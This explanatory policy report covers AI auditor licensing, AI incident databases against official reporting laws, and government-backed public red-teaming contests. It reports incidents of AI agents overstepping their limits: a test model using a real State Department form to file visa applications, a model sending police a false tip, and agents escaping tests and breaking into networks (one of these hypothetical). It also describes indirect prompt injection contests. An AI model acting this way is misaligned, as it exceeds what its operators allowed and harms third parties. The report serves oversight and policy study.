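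The office has also sought outside help by contract. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, in six lots covering subjects such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Non-profit evaluators could bid alone or in groups. Such a contract builds on informal work if the winner can still publish and choose its other projects, but it comes closer to absorption if the winner works mainly on confidential tests for the regulator.

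### What a small evaluator would have to do

A hypothetical non-profit with 15 staff, all researchers, might want both to audit a developer under the Illinois law and to hold California's IVO title.

In Illinois, an existing evaluator has no licensing body to apply to, so it has to convince a developer that it is competent. If its researchers know how to test models but have never conducted an audit, they would need to learn the auditing conventions for sampling, documentation and evidence, or bring in an accountant. The audit report must describe the method, list everyone who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

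In California, a non-profit evaluator must register before it sells any audit of compliance with the state's laws. It must pay a fee, file its procedures, check its staff's recent employers and keep its audit records for ten years. To be designated an independent verification organization (IVO), it must also submit its qualifications, benchmarks and methods and, starting a year after designation, report annually on changes to its funding and governance. Cybersecurity lapses can count against an IVO, so an incident like the theft of METR's key in August could put its designation at risk.

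A 15-person group could manage the audit itself. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 person-weeks. A group that size has about 690 person-weeks in a year, so a similar job would use 4 percent of its time. The fixed costs are harder to bear, because a single full-time compliance officer would be one-fifteenth of the staff, while a large accounting firm already employs hundreds of them.

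California could reduce this burden. SB 813 requires the agency to accept, where practicable, reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. Kalkar and colleagues recommend letting a small IVO show its quality with detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations, without a dedicated compliance team. They would also let several small groups work as a consortium, with one group accountable for the result.

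### Who gains from licensing?

Large firms have the clearest advantage. An accounting firm already has audit procedures, insurance and a relationship with the client's finance department, and it can hire or subcontract the few AI specialists it needs. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026 to set up an evaluation practice, so large firms were entering the field well before any audit became compulsory. If METR's researchers ended up as subcontractors on audits led by such firms, they would have more income but less say over what to examine and publish.

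Small evaluators' best protection is that the big firms need them. Nobody can judge a test for deceptive behaviour by applying accounting rules, and a developer that wants to convince a sceptical public has reason to choose an evaluator that safety researchers respect. But that reason is weaker where the law requires only proof of compliance, as in Illinois.

Licensing could also keep the field focused on catastrophic risk. Illinois defines it as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through specified routes such as weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping control. Both federal proposals also focus on catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this focus defines danger according to developers' priorities and neglects more common harms, which depend on how an employer or a public agency uses a model.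 The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an independent check.

Their point holds better for Illinois and Congress than for the other states. California's IVO law refers to risks from AI systems in general, and Connecticut can set standards for everyday harms. Starting with catastrophic risks is also defensible when experts are scarce, because an employer can test a recruitment tool on its own records but can't find out whether a frontier model would help to build a weapon. The risk is that the first evaluators to get licences then train the next ones and write the standards, so that subjects they never studied stay outside the field. Britain dropped bias from its institute's work, which shows that a government can leave such a gap open for years.

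A related worry is the field's narrow range of views. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that close ties between evaluators and developers' staff could produce a "monoculture". Licensing didn't cause this problem, and fair criteria could bring in newcomers from medicine, engineering or disability rights. But California's law is not an encouraging start, because its working groups on standards must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, while the agency consults consumer and labour groups, among others, only "as appropriate".

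Several of these critics have a stake in the outcome. The paper's four authors work for organisations that include Humane Intelligence and Civitaas Insights, which would gain customers if laws required evaluation of AI wherever companies use it. Supporters of frontier auditing have interests too. They include evaluators whose staff helped to write the paper by Brundage and colleagues, and Fathom, which also has a staff member among that paper's co-authors and which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names as the source of the bill. Neither side's financial interest makes its argument wrong, but it helps to explain why each wants the law to begin with the kind of evaluation it already does.

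Another objection is that licensing might certify methods that don't work. Kalkar and colleagues note that there are not yet any agreed criteria for accrediting AI evaluators, or an institution to do it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, raised a similar concern about that bill, saying that the field was still developing and audits were costly. Ohio's pending bill would partly address the objection by letting the state revoke a licence if an evaluator's methods became obsolete.

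The strongest reason to accept these risks is that evaluators now depend on developers' goodwill for access. Under the Illinois law, a company that dismissed its auditor would have to hire another, and the new one would have the same right to documents. A licence could also help an evaluator refuse improper requests, because agreeing to them might mean losing the right to work for anyone else.

This protection is incomplete while developers choose and pay their auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't solve this, because a developer can still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a non-profit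 "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. A pooled fund from which someone other than the developer paid the auditor would go further, but none of the state laws includes one.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, which would help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The first matches the best of current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor could probably satisfy the Illinois law without reaching the second level.

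Requiring audits is likely to help the existing evaluators, while licensing could help or harm them, depending on who issues the licences. Both judgements are provisional because no developer has yet undergone an audit under the Illinois law, California hasn't written its criteria, and the EU's enforcement powers are four months old. The first Illinois audit reports, due from 2028, will list the people who carried out the audits, which will show whether developers hired specialist evaluators, accounting firms or both. A year later, California's register will give the first public count of AI auditors.

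## Have official reporting schemes used the volunteer incident databases or duplicated them?

Official reporting schemes have duplicated little of the volunteer databases' work so far, because the two mostly cover different events. Laws in California, New York and the EU require AI developers to send officials confidential reports of rare, severe failures, while volunteers keep public records of any harm that reaches the news. The main exception is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries. It drew on the largest volunteer database to design a common reporting form, but it also runs an automated monitor that covers much of the same news as that database.

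### How the AI Incident Database works

Anyone can submit a report, typically a news article, to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment. The harm need only be alleged because volunteers can't investigate it. Articles about the same event share one incident number.

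Some submissions describe a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of researchers who showed that small changes to a street sign could fool an AI system. Nobody had exploited the weakness, so the editors filed it as an "issue". The paper also proposes the label "variant" for an incident in which the same system fails again in the same way.

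Even with these rules, editors face difficult choices. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped produce false accusations of tax fraud against many families, and some of their children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended. Editors could also count the scandal as one incident or as one per family. Chatbots make the counting problem worse, because a rare error can affect thousands of users.

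After an incident enters the database, people and software classify it. One set of categories, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the harm. Another describes what the system was for, how it worked and why it probably failed. By 2024, editors had applied the first set to 214 of more than 750 incidents and the second to 188. The database was therefore good for looking up past cases but a weak basis for statistics on what causes AI failures.

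The database held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk at a NIST workshop. In 2024 it had about four reports for each incident, and at that ratio it would now contain roughly 1,500 incidents. In the acknowledgements, McGregor names only Daniel Atherton as the editing team, and also thanks the wider community and groups from the non-profit Arcadia Impact. CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, which summarises a 2024 report, found that incident databases relied mainly on reports from the public, volunteer data entry and irregular donations.

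A rising incident count doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous, because people may be using it more or journalists may be covering it more closely. McGregor compares this with self-driving cars, which can become safer per mile while driving more miles. The database doesn't record how much AI is used, so it can't be used to work out whether the rate of harm is rising.

### How the other databases differ

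| Database | What it covers | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms involving AI | Public submissions that human editors review |
| AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) | Incidents and controversies, including some that involve simpler algorithms | Public reports, selected by its own method |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Weaknesses in AI systems, whether or not anyone has been hurt | Findings about flaws in AI systems |
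| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Harms, and events that could plausibly lead to harm | News articles that language models sort |

CSET found that the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor each used their own definitions and categories, which makes their figures hard to compare.

The OECD monitor differs most in its use of automation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the company Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. One OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels each remaining event, and each article in it, as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The event takes the most common label. A third model writes a summary, fills in details such as the severity of the harm, and merges entries that seem to describe the same event.

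The OECD gives two figures for the monitor's output, about 10 entries a day and about 30. Even the lower figure comes to about 3,650 a year, more than twice the estimated number of incidents the volunteers have recorded since 2018. But the monitor includes many entries that the volunteers would not call incidents. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI warned that its next models might pose high cybersecurity risks. The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) lists that warning as a hazard, with an AI-generated explanation that the harm was plausible but had not happened.

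Automation makes the monitor fast but less reliable. The OECD doesn't verify the information, and the software adds articles to an event for only four days, so it is likely to treat later coverage as a separate event. It could split a story that emerged over several years, like the Dutch scandal, into many entries, whereas a human editor could recognise it as one event.

### What the OECD took from the volunteers

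The volunteers and the OECD influenced each other's definitions. In December 2022, McGregor and colleagues wrote that their organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, was contributing to a two-tier OECD scheme similar to its own division between incidents and issues. In May 2024 the OECD adopted two-tier definitions, with "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential harm. The volunteers then planned to align their "issues" with the OECD's "hazards".

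The OECD next designed a common form for describing incidents. According to *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, its staff studied four sources and found 88 criteria for describing an AI system or an incident. They cut these to 29, based on relevance, frequency and advice from policymakers and AI experts. Seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity and the connection between the AI system and the harm. The other 22 cover subjects such as the system's task and the economic setting.

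Of the four sources, only the AI Incident Database came from outside the OECD. The others were the OECD's system for classifying AI, its portal for product recalls and its incident monitor. The OECD's acknowledgement documents a link between the volunteers' work and the official form, but it doesn't show how many of the 29 criteria came from the database. McGregor adds that the framework prompted work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body, and at the International Organization for Standardization. McGregor founded the database and so has an interest in making that connection.

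The framework clearly builds on informal work, but the monitor is closer to duplicating it. The monitor's published method since November 2024 starts from Event Registry's news articles and doesn't mention the volunteers' records. The OECD's plan to accept public submissions is a greater risk to the volunteers, because people with something to report may prefer an intergovernmental body to a small non-profit.

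The OECD can't force anyone to fill in its form. The reporting duties come from laws, which use much narrower definitions.

### What developers must report by law

California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
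- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses essentially the same definition but shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). The act and a similar duty in Illinois both take effect at the start of 2027.

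The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises them as an initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

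| Scheme | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate public authority | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report from that office |
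| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing routinely, because the Act protects confidential information |

None of the three schemes sends its reports to the volunteer databases. California's annual summary might show how many incidents developers reported, but a database editor could not use an anonymous total to write an entry about a particular system.

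The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. A separate duty requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. That duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them. A delay would leave the volunteer databases as the main public source on everyday failures for longer, but would not affect frontier developers' duty to report to the AI Office.

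The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was an early test of these laws. California officials said it did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but this guidance isn't binding.

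Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the American definition. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, found that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI developers and the companies that AI agents had broken into. The compulsory schemes have therefore added little so far to what the public or the volunteers know.

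### Voluntary reports and the White House demand

Developers have started to publish more about their own failures. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed its role in an incident where AI agents filled a German wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters had reported that the company's leaders knew about it weeks earlier. The Next Web noted that the incident didn't fit neatly into either of the EU Code's categories, security breaches and serious harm.

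On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose cases of unintended behaviour by its models. OpenAI published six reports of such cases with it, all on behaviour from the previous six months. Volunteers can use these reports because they are public, but OpenAI wrote the rules on what to disclose and can change them.

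Anthropic's disclosures in October provoked a stronger response from the US government. A model the company was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found and used the real one. The department processed none of the applications. In July, another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and the company did not notice until late September.

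On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". They called this "not optional" but did not explain how the government would enforce it or what the penalties would be (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the public. If it demands the same of other companies, this will help the volunteers more than any of the reporting laws.

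Days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting incidents. The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance. According to Hoefer, it defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises the limits its operator set. The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also gives companies channels for reporting control incidents and near-misses to the three agencies. It therefore asks for much more than the state laws do, but it is voluntary.

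### One incident in four systems

A hypothetical incident shows how these systems fit together. On 1 March 2027, a frontier developer discovers that an AI agent has escaped from an internal test and broken into a warehouse company's network. The agent copied customer records and stopped the conveyor belts for a day. It didn't try to deceive its developer, and nobody was hurt. The developer sells its models in Europe and has signed the EU's Code.

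California and New York require no report, because the loss of control caused no death or injury and there was no deception. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so the developer would probably have to tell the AI Office by 6 March. A developer that had not signed the Code could argue that the AI Act didn't oblige it to report the break-in. The White House would expect to be told immediately, though it has announced no penalty for failing to report.

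The AI Incident Database would have no record of the event unless the developer, the warehouse company or a journalist made it public. Otherwise, the AI Office and perhaps the White House would know about a serious failure that appeared in no public record.

Now suppose that the agent also restarted a conveyor belt and broke a worker's arm.

| System | Nobody is hurt | A worker breaks an arm |
|---|---|---|
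| California | No report | Report due by 16 March |
| New York | No report | Report due by 4 March |
| EU AI Office | Report probably due by 6 March | Report due by 6 March |
| AI Incident Database | An entry only if the event becomes public | The same, but an injury is more likely to reach the news |

The developer would now have to report the same event to three authorities on three deadlines. These schemes duplicate one another more than they duplicate the volunteer databases. If an editor recorded the accident from a local newspaper, the public entry would still contain different facts from the official reports. The developer's reports might explain how the agent escaped, while the newspaper might have interviewed the worker, whom no official scheme requires the developer to consult.

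Officials would not learn of some other incidents because no frontier developer would know about them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting partly for this reason. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available AI models can power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. If criminals ran such a worm on their own computers, the company that made the model might never find out. The victims could report the attack to a volunteer database, but New York's law concerns reports from large developers.

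The legal reporting schemes and the volunteer databases mostly record different events, with a small overlap when a severe failure becomes public. There is no sign that the laws have sidelined the volunteers. The AI Incident Database had just over 3,000 reports in 2024 and twice as many by May 2026. Growing use of AI probably explains most of that increase, and New York's law had not yet taken effect, so the figures can't rule out a future loss of attention or submissions.

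### Why the databases never joined up

The volunteers had hoped for much closer cooperation. In 2022 McGregor and colleagues wrote that they were adapting the database's software so that countries, regulators and companies could share records. They also planned common incident identifiers so that several databases could refer to the same event. McGregor calls this arrangement a federation. It had not appeared by June 2026, which McGregor blamed on companies' legal liability and the politics of collecting safety data.

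Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from keeping frank records of harm, and Hoefer adds that a good incident report reveals what engineers knew and when they knew it. According to McGregor, many companies instead collect complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which contain some of the same information without describing it as harm. McGregor advises them to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing their liability. That could make products safer, but outsiders would learn nothing from it.

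Governments have a different difficulty, because no regulator has a tradition of tracking harm from software the way the US Consumer Product Safety Commission collects data on dangerous products. The commission had to fight for that authority, and some people still contest it. Powerful companies also have a reason to oppose a public list of harms, since it could cost them money in court.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their models' misbehaviour even though those accounts might help someone sue them, which complicates the argument about liability. But they were under heavy pressure, and none of the cases described here involved a physical injury. They also published the accounts on their own websites, so volunteers still have to find them and copy them into a common format. Fear of liability may therefore explain companies' silence about injured customers better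 than it explains the lack of shared records for other failures.

According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Super Intelligence Force has since urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. This would not stop private lawsuits, which are McGregor's main concern.

Secrecy in the official schemes is another obstacle to federation. California exempts its reports from public-records law, so volunteers can't demand copies. The exemption might make developers willing to tell the state more, but it also makes what they report harder to share with other databases.

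### Should governments begin with security incidents?

McGregor recommends that governments first collect only AI security incidents and broaden their schemes later. Companies already work together to fix security flaws, and governments have long coordinated that work, for example through the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Sharing such data also causes less political conflict than publishing a list of injured customers. McGregor would count some misuse as a security matter too, because a company's safeguards have failed if its model answers a request they should have blocked.

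NIST has partly followed this approach. At its workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, divided incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. They planned to update existing cybersecurity guidance for attacks and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), and McGregor spoke there. The volunteers therefore had a chance to influence NIST's plans, although NIST has not credited them with any specific part.

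The best argument against starting with security is that it would leave out most of the failures on record. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, told the same workshop about an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, about 95 percent of which involved no attacker. The figure is out of date, because cheap tools for making deepfakes have since made deliberate misuse much more common. It also depends on what journalists found out, and companies may hide attacks they notice. But even if the true share of incidents without an attacker were half as large, a scheme that covered only attacks would still miss nearly half of all incidents.

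It would miss, for example, a case the OECD describes, in which a man spent ten days in jail after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a handbag thief. Nobody had attacked the system. The visa applications would not count either if "security" meant attacks on AI, because nobody had hacked Anthropic's model or told it to use the real form. The new federal guidance distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, in which the computer system or its data is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI is the source of the trouble.

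Starting with security could also make the scheme harder to broaden later. McGregor and Kathrin Grosse, writing for the OECD, found that security specialists and the wider safety community have different priorities and methods, and that imposing one group's rules on the other slows adoption. An agency that spent five years building its forms, staff and habits around cyberattacks might have to start again before it could handle reports about a discriminatory hiring tool. McGregor's proposal to label the data as "AI security incident" data would reduce confusion, but the scheme would still miss incidents unrelated to security.

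McGregor is probably right that a legislature would accept a security scheme first. But that scheme would leave volunteers to record most everyday harm for years, and donors might wrongly assume that the government had taken over the whole job.

### A new national database or an existing one?

A bill in Congress could determine whether the US government builds on the volunteers' work or duplicates it. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 18 June. It would direct NIST, in consultation with CISA, to set up a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking AI flaws, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. The programme would cover both safety and security, a broader scope than McGregor recommends starting with. McGregor still welcomes the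 bill because it concentrates on definitions and voluntary reporting.

Under a revised text published by the House Science Committee (2026), NIST would have to seek to convene non-profits, civil society groups, companies, academics and federal agencies to work on common definitions. That would give the volunteers a way to contribute what they have learned from eight years of deciding which events to count. The bill also provides for a national database, which could be new or adapted from an existing one, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9333 (119th) Bill Overview*.

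Modifying an existing database could bring the volunteers money and save NIST from repeating their work, but NIST might also take control of what the editors publish. A new database would not necessarily duplicate theirs, since companies might report flaws to it that never reach the news.

A competing bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would require certain developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. Unlike H.R. 9333, it could reveal incidents that companies would never report voluntarily. But unless the law also required the Commerce Department to publish the reports, the volunteer databases would still depend on journalists, victims and the companies themselves for information.

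## Have governments protected, hired or passed over independent red-teamers and bug hunters?

Governments have often used the work of independent red-teamers but have done little to protect them. The White House backed their best-known event, NIST used hundreds of volunteers in a pilot study, and the UK institute has helped pay for public contests. But someone who tests a model without an invitation still risks a ban or a lawsuit, and companies rather than legislators have offered most of the protection since 2023.

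### DEF CON 2023

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, an annual hackers' convention in Las Vegas, tried to make eight AI language models misbehave. Humane Intelligence ran the exercise with SeedAI and AI Village. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that supplied models, according to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire).

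The White House had announced the event that May, when it brought leading AI companies together. Mislove (2023) explained in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the White House science office had helped design the challenge around the risks in two government documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The organisers still ran the event and published the results, so the government built on their work without taking it over. White House support may have persuaded rival companies to let hackers attack their models side by side, but the companies also had their own reason to take part, because they would get the data.

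Over two and a half days, the participants held more than 17,000 conversations with the models and submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. ITPro Today reported success rates of 76 percent for attempts to produce faulty mathematics, 61 percent for geographic misinformation and 45 percent for legal misinformation. Making a chatbot break its own rules was much harder.

The most successful approaches looked much like ordinary use, according to the executive summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). People who meant no harm might therefore get false or biased answers, for example by mentioning their own opinions. The models usually matched the tone of aggressive messages but did not push users towards more extreme views.

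Readers can't use the results to rank the companies. The dataset did not identify which company's model produced each answer, and some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied finished products with extra filters. But the organisers put the conversations online for other researchers, which later official exercises have rarely done.

The hackers held another event in 2024, which CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called less flashy and more procedural. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 people used Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, to look for flaws in OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the Allen Institute's safety programme paid for findings that showed a need to correct the public documentation. The third event, described in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, offered bounties for mistakes and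 gaps in the tests that developers use to measure their models. This gives hackers a way to check professional evaluators' work.

### From the hackers' convention to NIST

Humane Intelligence then brought public red-teaming into government, recruiting testers in September and October 2024 for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a NIST research programme. Any adult living in the United States could apply, and 457 people enrolled, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). Several of the paper's authors work for Humane Intelligence and so had an interest in showing that such exercises succeed.

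NIST chose three harmless tasks to stand in for dangerous ones. In one, testers tried to make an application reveal the plot of a television series, which represented private or dangerous information. In the other two, they tried to get recipes that ignored a user's dietary needs and directions to places that did not exist. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

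NIST also tested the applications with a fixed list of questions and with ordinary users. NIST (2025) gives example results for one application per task, with risk scored from 0 to 10. Red-teamers produced a higher risk score than the fixed questions for the travel planner (2.88 against 0.72) and the television guide (3.55 against 2.29), but a lower one for the meal planner (3.39 against 6.30). Three applications are too few to show which method works best, but the scores suggest that red-teamers and fixed questions find different problems.

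The pilot's results were also hard to judge. Before calibration, the people labelling the conversations marked 185 violations of an application's rules, but answered "unable to determine" 111 times. A programme that recruits thousands of volunteers would also need many more judges.

The second exercise took place at the CAMLIS cybersecurity conference on 24–26 October 2024. The organisers chose red-teamers from the 30 best performers in the ARIA pilot and split them into two teams. Four developers submitted office software that used generative AI. The teams attacked it in six categories of risk taken from a guide by NIST, a standards agency, and also judged whether the guide was useful for red-teaming.

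The public never saw their report. A participant wrote in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025) that it documented the weaknesses the teams had found and how they had exploited them. WIRED reported in August 2025 that NIST had not published it. Anonymous sources told the magazine that officials feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration, and the participant hinted at the same explanation by noting that it was January 2025. A year after the exercise, Kennedy and colleagues still referred only to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

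The timing fits the political explanation, but no public document confirms it. NIST published its report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025, under the Trump administration, so it had not withheld all its work with public red-teamers. Whatever the reason, the red-teamers' findings went unread for more than a year before the US centre stopped publishing its own findings. The hackers had published their own results in 2023, but after CAMLIS a government partner could keep the report from the public, which is a traceable case of sidelining.

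Government involvement can also lead to further work. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's media regulator ran an exercise on cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries. Kennedy and colleagues, who include a member of the regulator's staff, write that the exercise produced data for new tests and identified subjects the government is now pursuing.

### Contests backed by the UK institute

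The UK institute has supported public red-teaming mainly through Gray Swan, a security company whose website, the Arena, lets people attack AI models for prizes. In the company's first contest with the institute, participants tried to make AI agents leak private information or take forbidden actions. A second contest covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email.

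| | Agent Red-Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| When | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three weeks in late 2025 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22, including some not yet released | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |

In both contests, participants broke every model at least once. The agents worked with simulated tools and data, so the successful attacks harmed nobody. Prize money averaged about $86 per participant in each contest, but in the second, a small number of skilled people made most of the successful attacks and probably won much of the money.

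The UK institute and three AI companies sponsored the first contest, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Software judged the entries, and participants could appeal to the institute's experts. The US centre joined as a judge four days before the contest ended, as Gray Swan (2025) announced. For the second contest, the centre also helped plan the analysis.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains why a government tester would want help from the public. Attackers constantly change their methods, so a fixed test soon becomes too easy. A contest shows how a model holds up against people who adapt.

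Only a small part of the resulting data is public. After the first contest, the organisers turned 4,700 successful attacks into a test they planned to keep private, so that criminals could not copy the attacks and developers could not train their models to pass. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for the second contest. The British and American bodies received all the data, and each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on freely downloadable ones. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks, about 1 percent of the successful ones. All 95 worked on a freely downloadable model but on none of the commercial models.

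This secrecy is better justified than that of the CAMLIS report. Some attacks worked on models from several companies, so publishing them could have endangered products that millions of people use. The organisers also published their overall results, including each model's failure rate, and offered to run the private test for others on request. Independent researchers can therefore learn which models failed most often, but can't study most of the evidence.

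The institute's support probably mattered more at the start than it does now. Gray Swan has repeated the second contest several times, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) names the British and American bodies as partners. But in October 2026 Gray Swan announced its largest prize pool so far, $300,000, for a challenge with "leading AI labs". Official backing may have helped attract that money, or the companies may have wanted the tests anyway, since several are Gray Swan's customers.

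Another British agency, the research funder ARIA (not to be confused with NIST's programme of the same acronym), plans a bigger project. Its *Request for Proposal* (2026) sought a partner to build an arena for testing how securely AI agents deal with one another. Anyone in the world would be able to compete for a prize pool of several million pounds.

### The risks of testing uninvited

Contest participants have permission to attack the models. A researcher who, outside a contest, sends a commercial chatbot hundreds of abusive messages to test whether it insults some ethnic groups more readily than others is probably violating the company's usage policy, and therefore its terms of service. The company can then close the account or sue.

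A ban can end the research, because most leading models require an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. The paper also reports that some researchers choose milder subjects or show their findings only to close contacts, and that people who know a company's staff seem to get into its access programmes more easily.

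These observations came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how often such things happen. Better evidence was still scarce that October. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that real examples of deterred research would help make the case for legal protection.

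Criminal law adds a smaller risk. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people under the federal computer misuse law for good-faith security research. Its definition covers testing for security flaws but not studying ethnic insults. Geiger argued that the law should also explicitly protect research on bias, discrimination and harmful output. The department's policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

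British researchers may get even less. The government has been drafting a legal defence for security researchers under the Computer Misuse Act. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for such researchers, reported in June that the defence would cover only 300 of 69,600 people. A broader draft from Latvia's defence ministry, published for comment in July, would allow researchers to probe the systems of organisations covered by the country's cybersecurity law.

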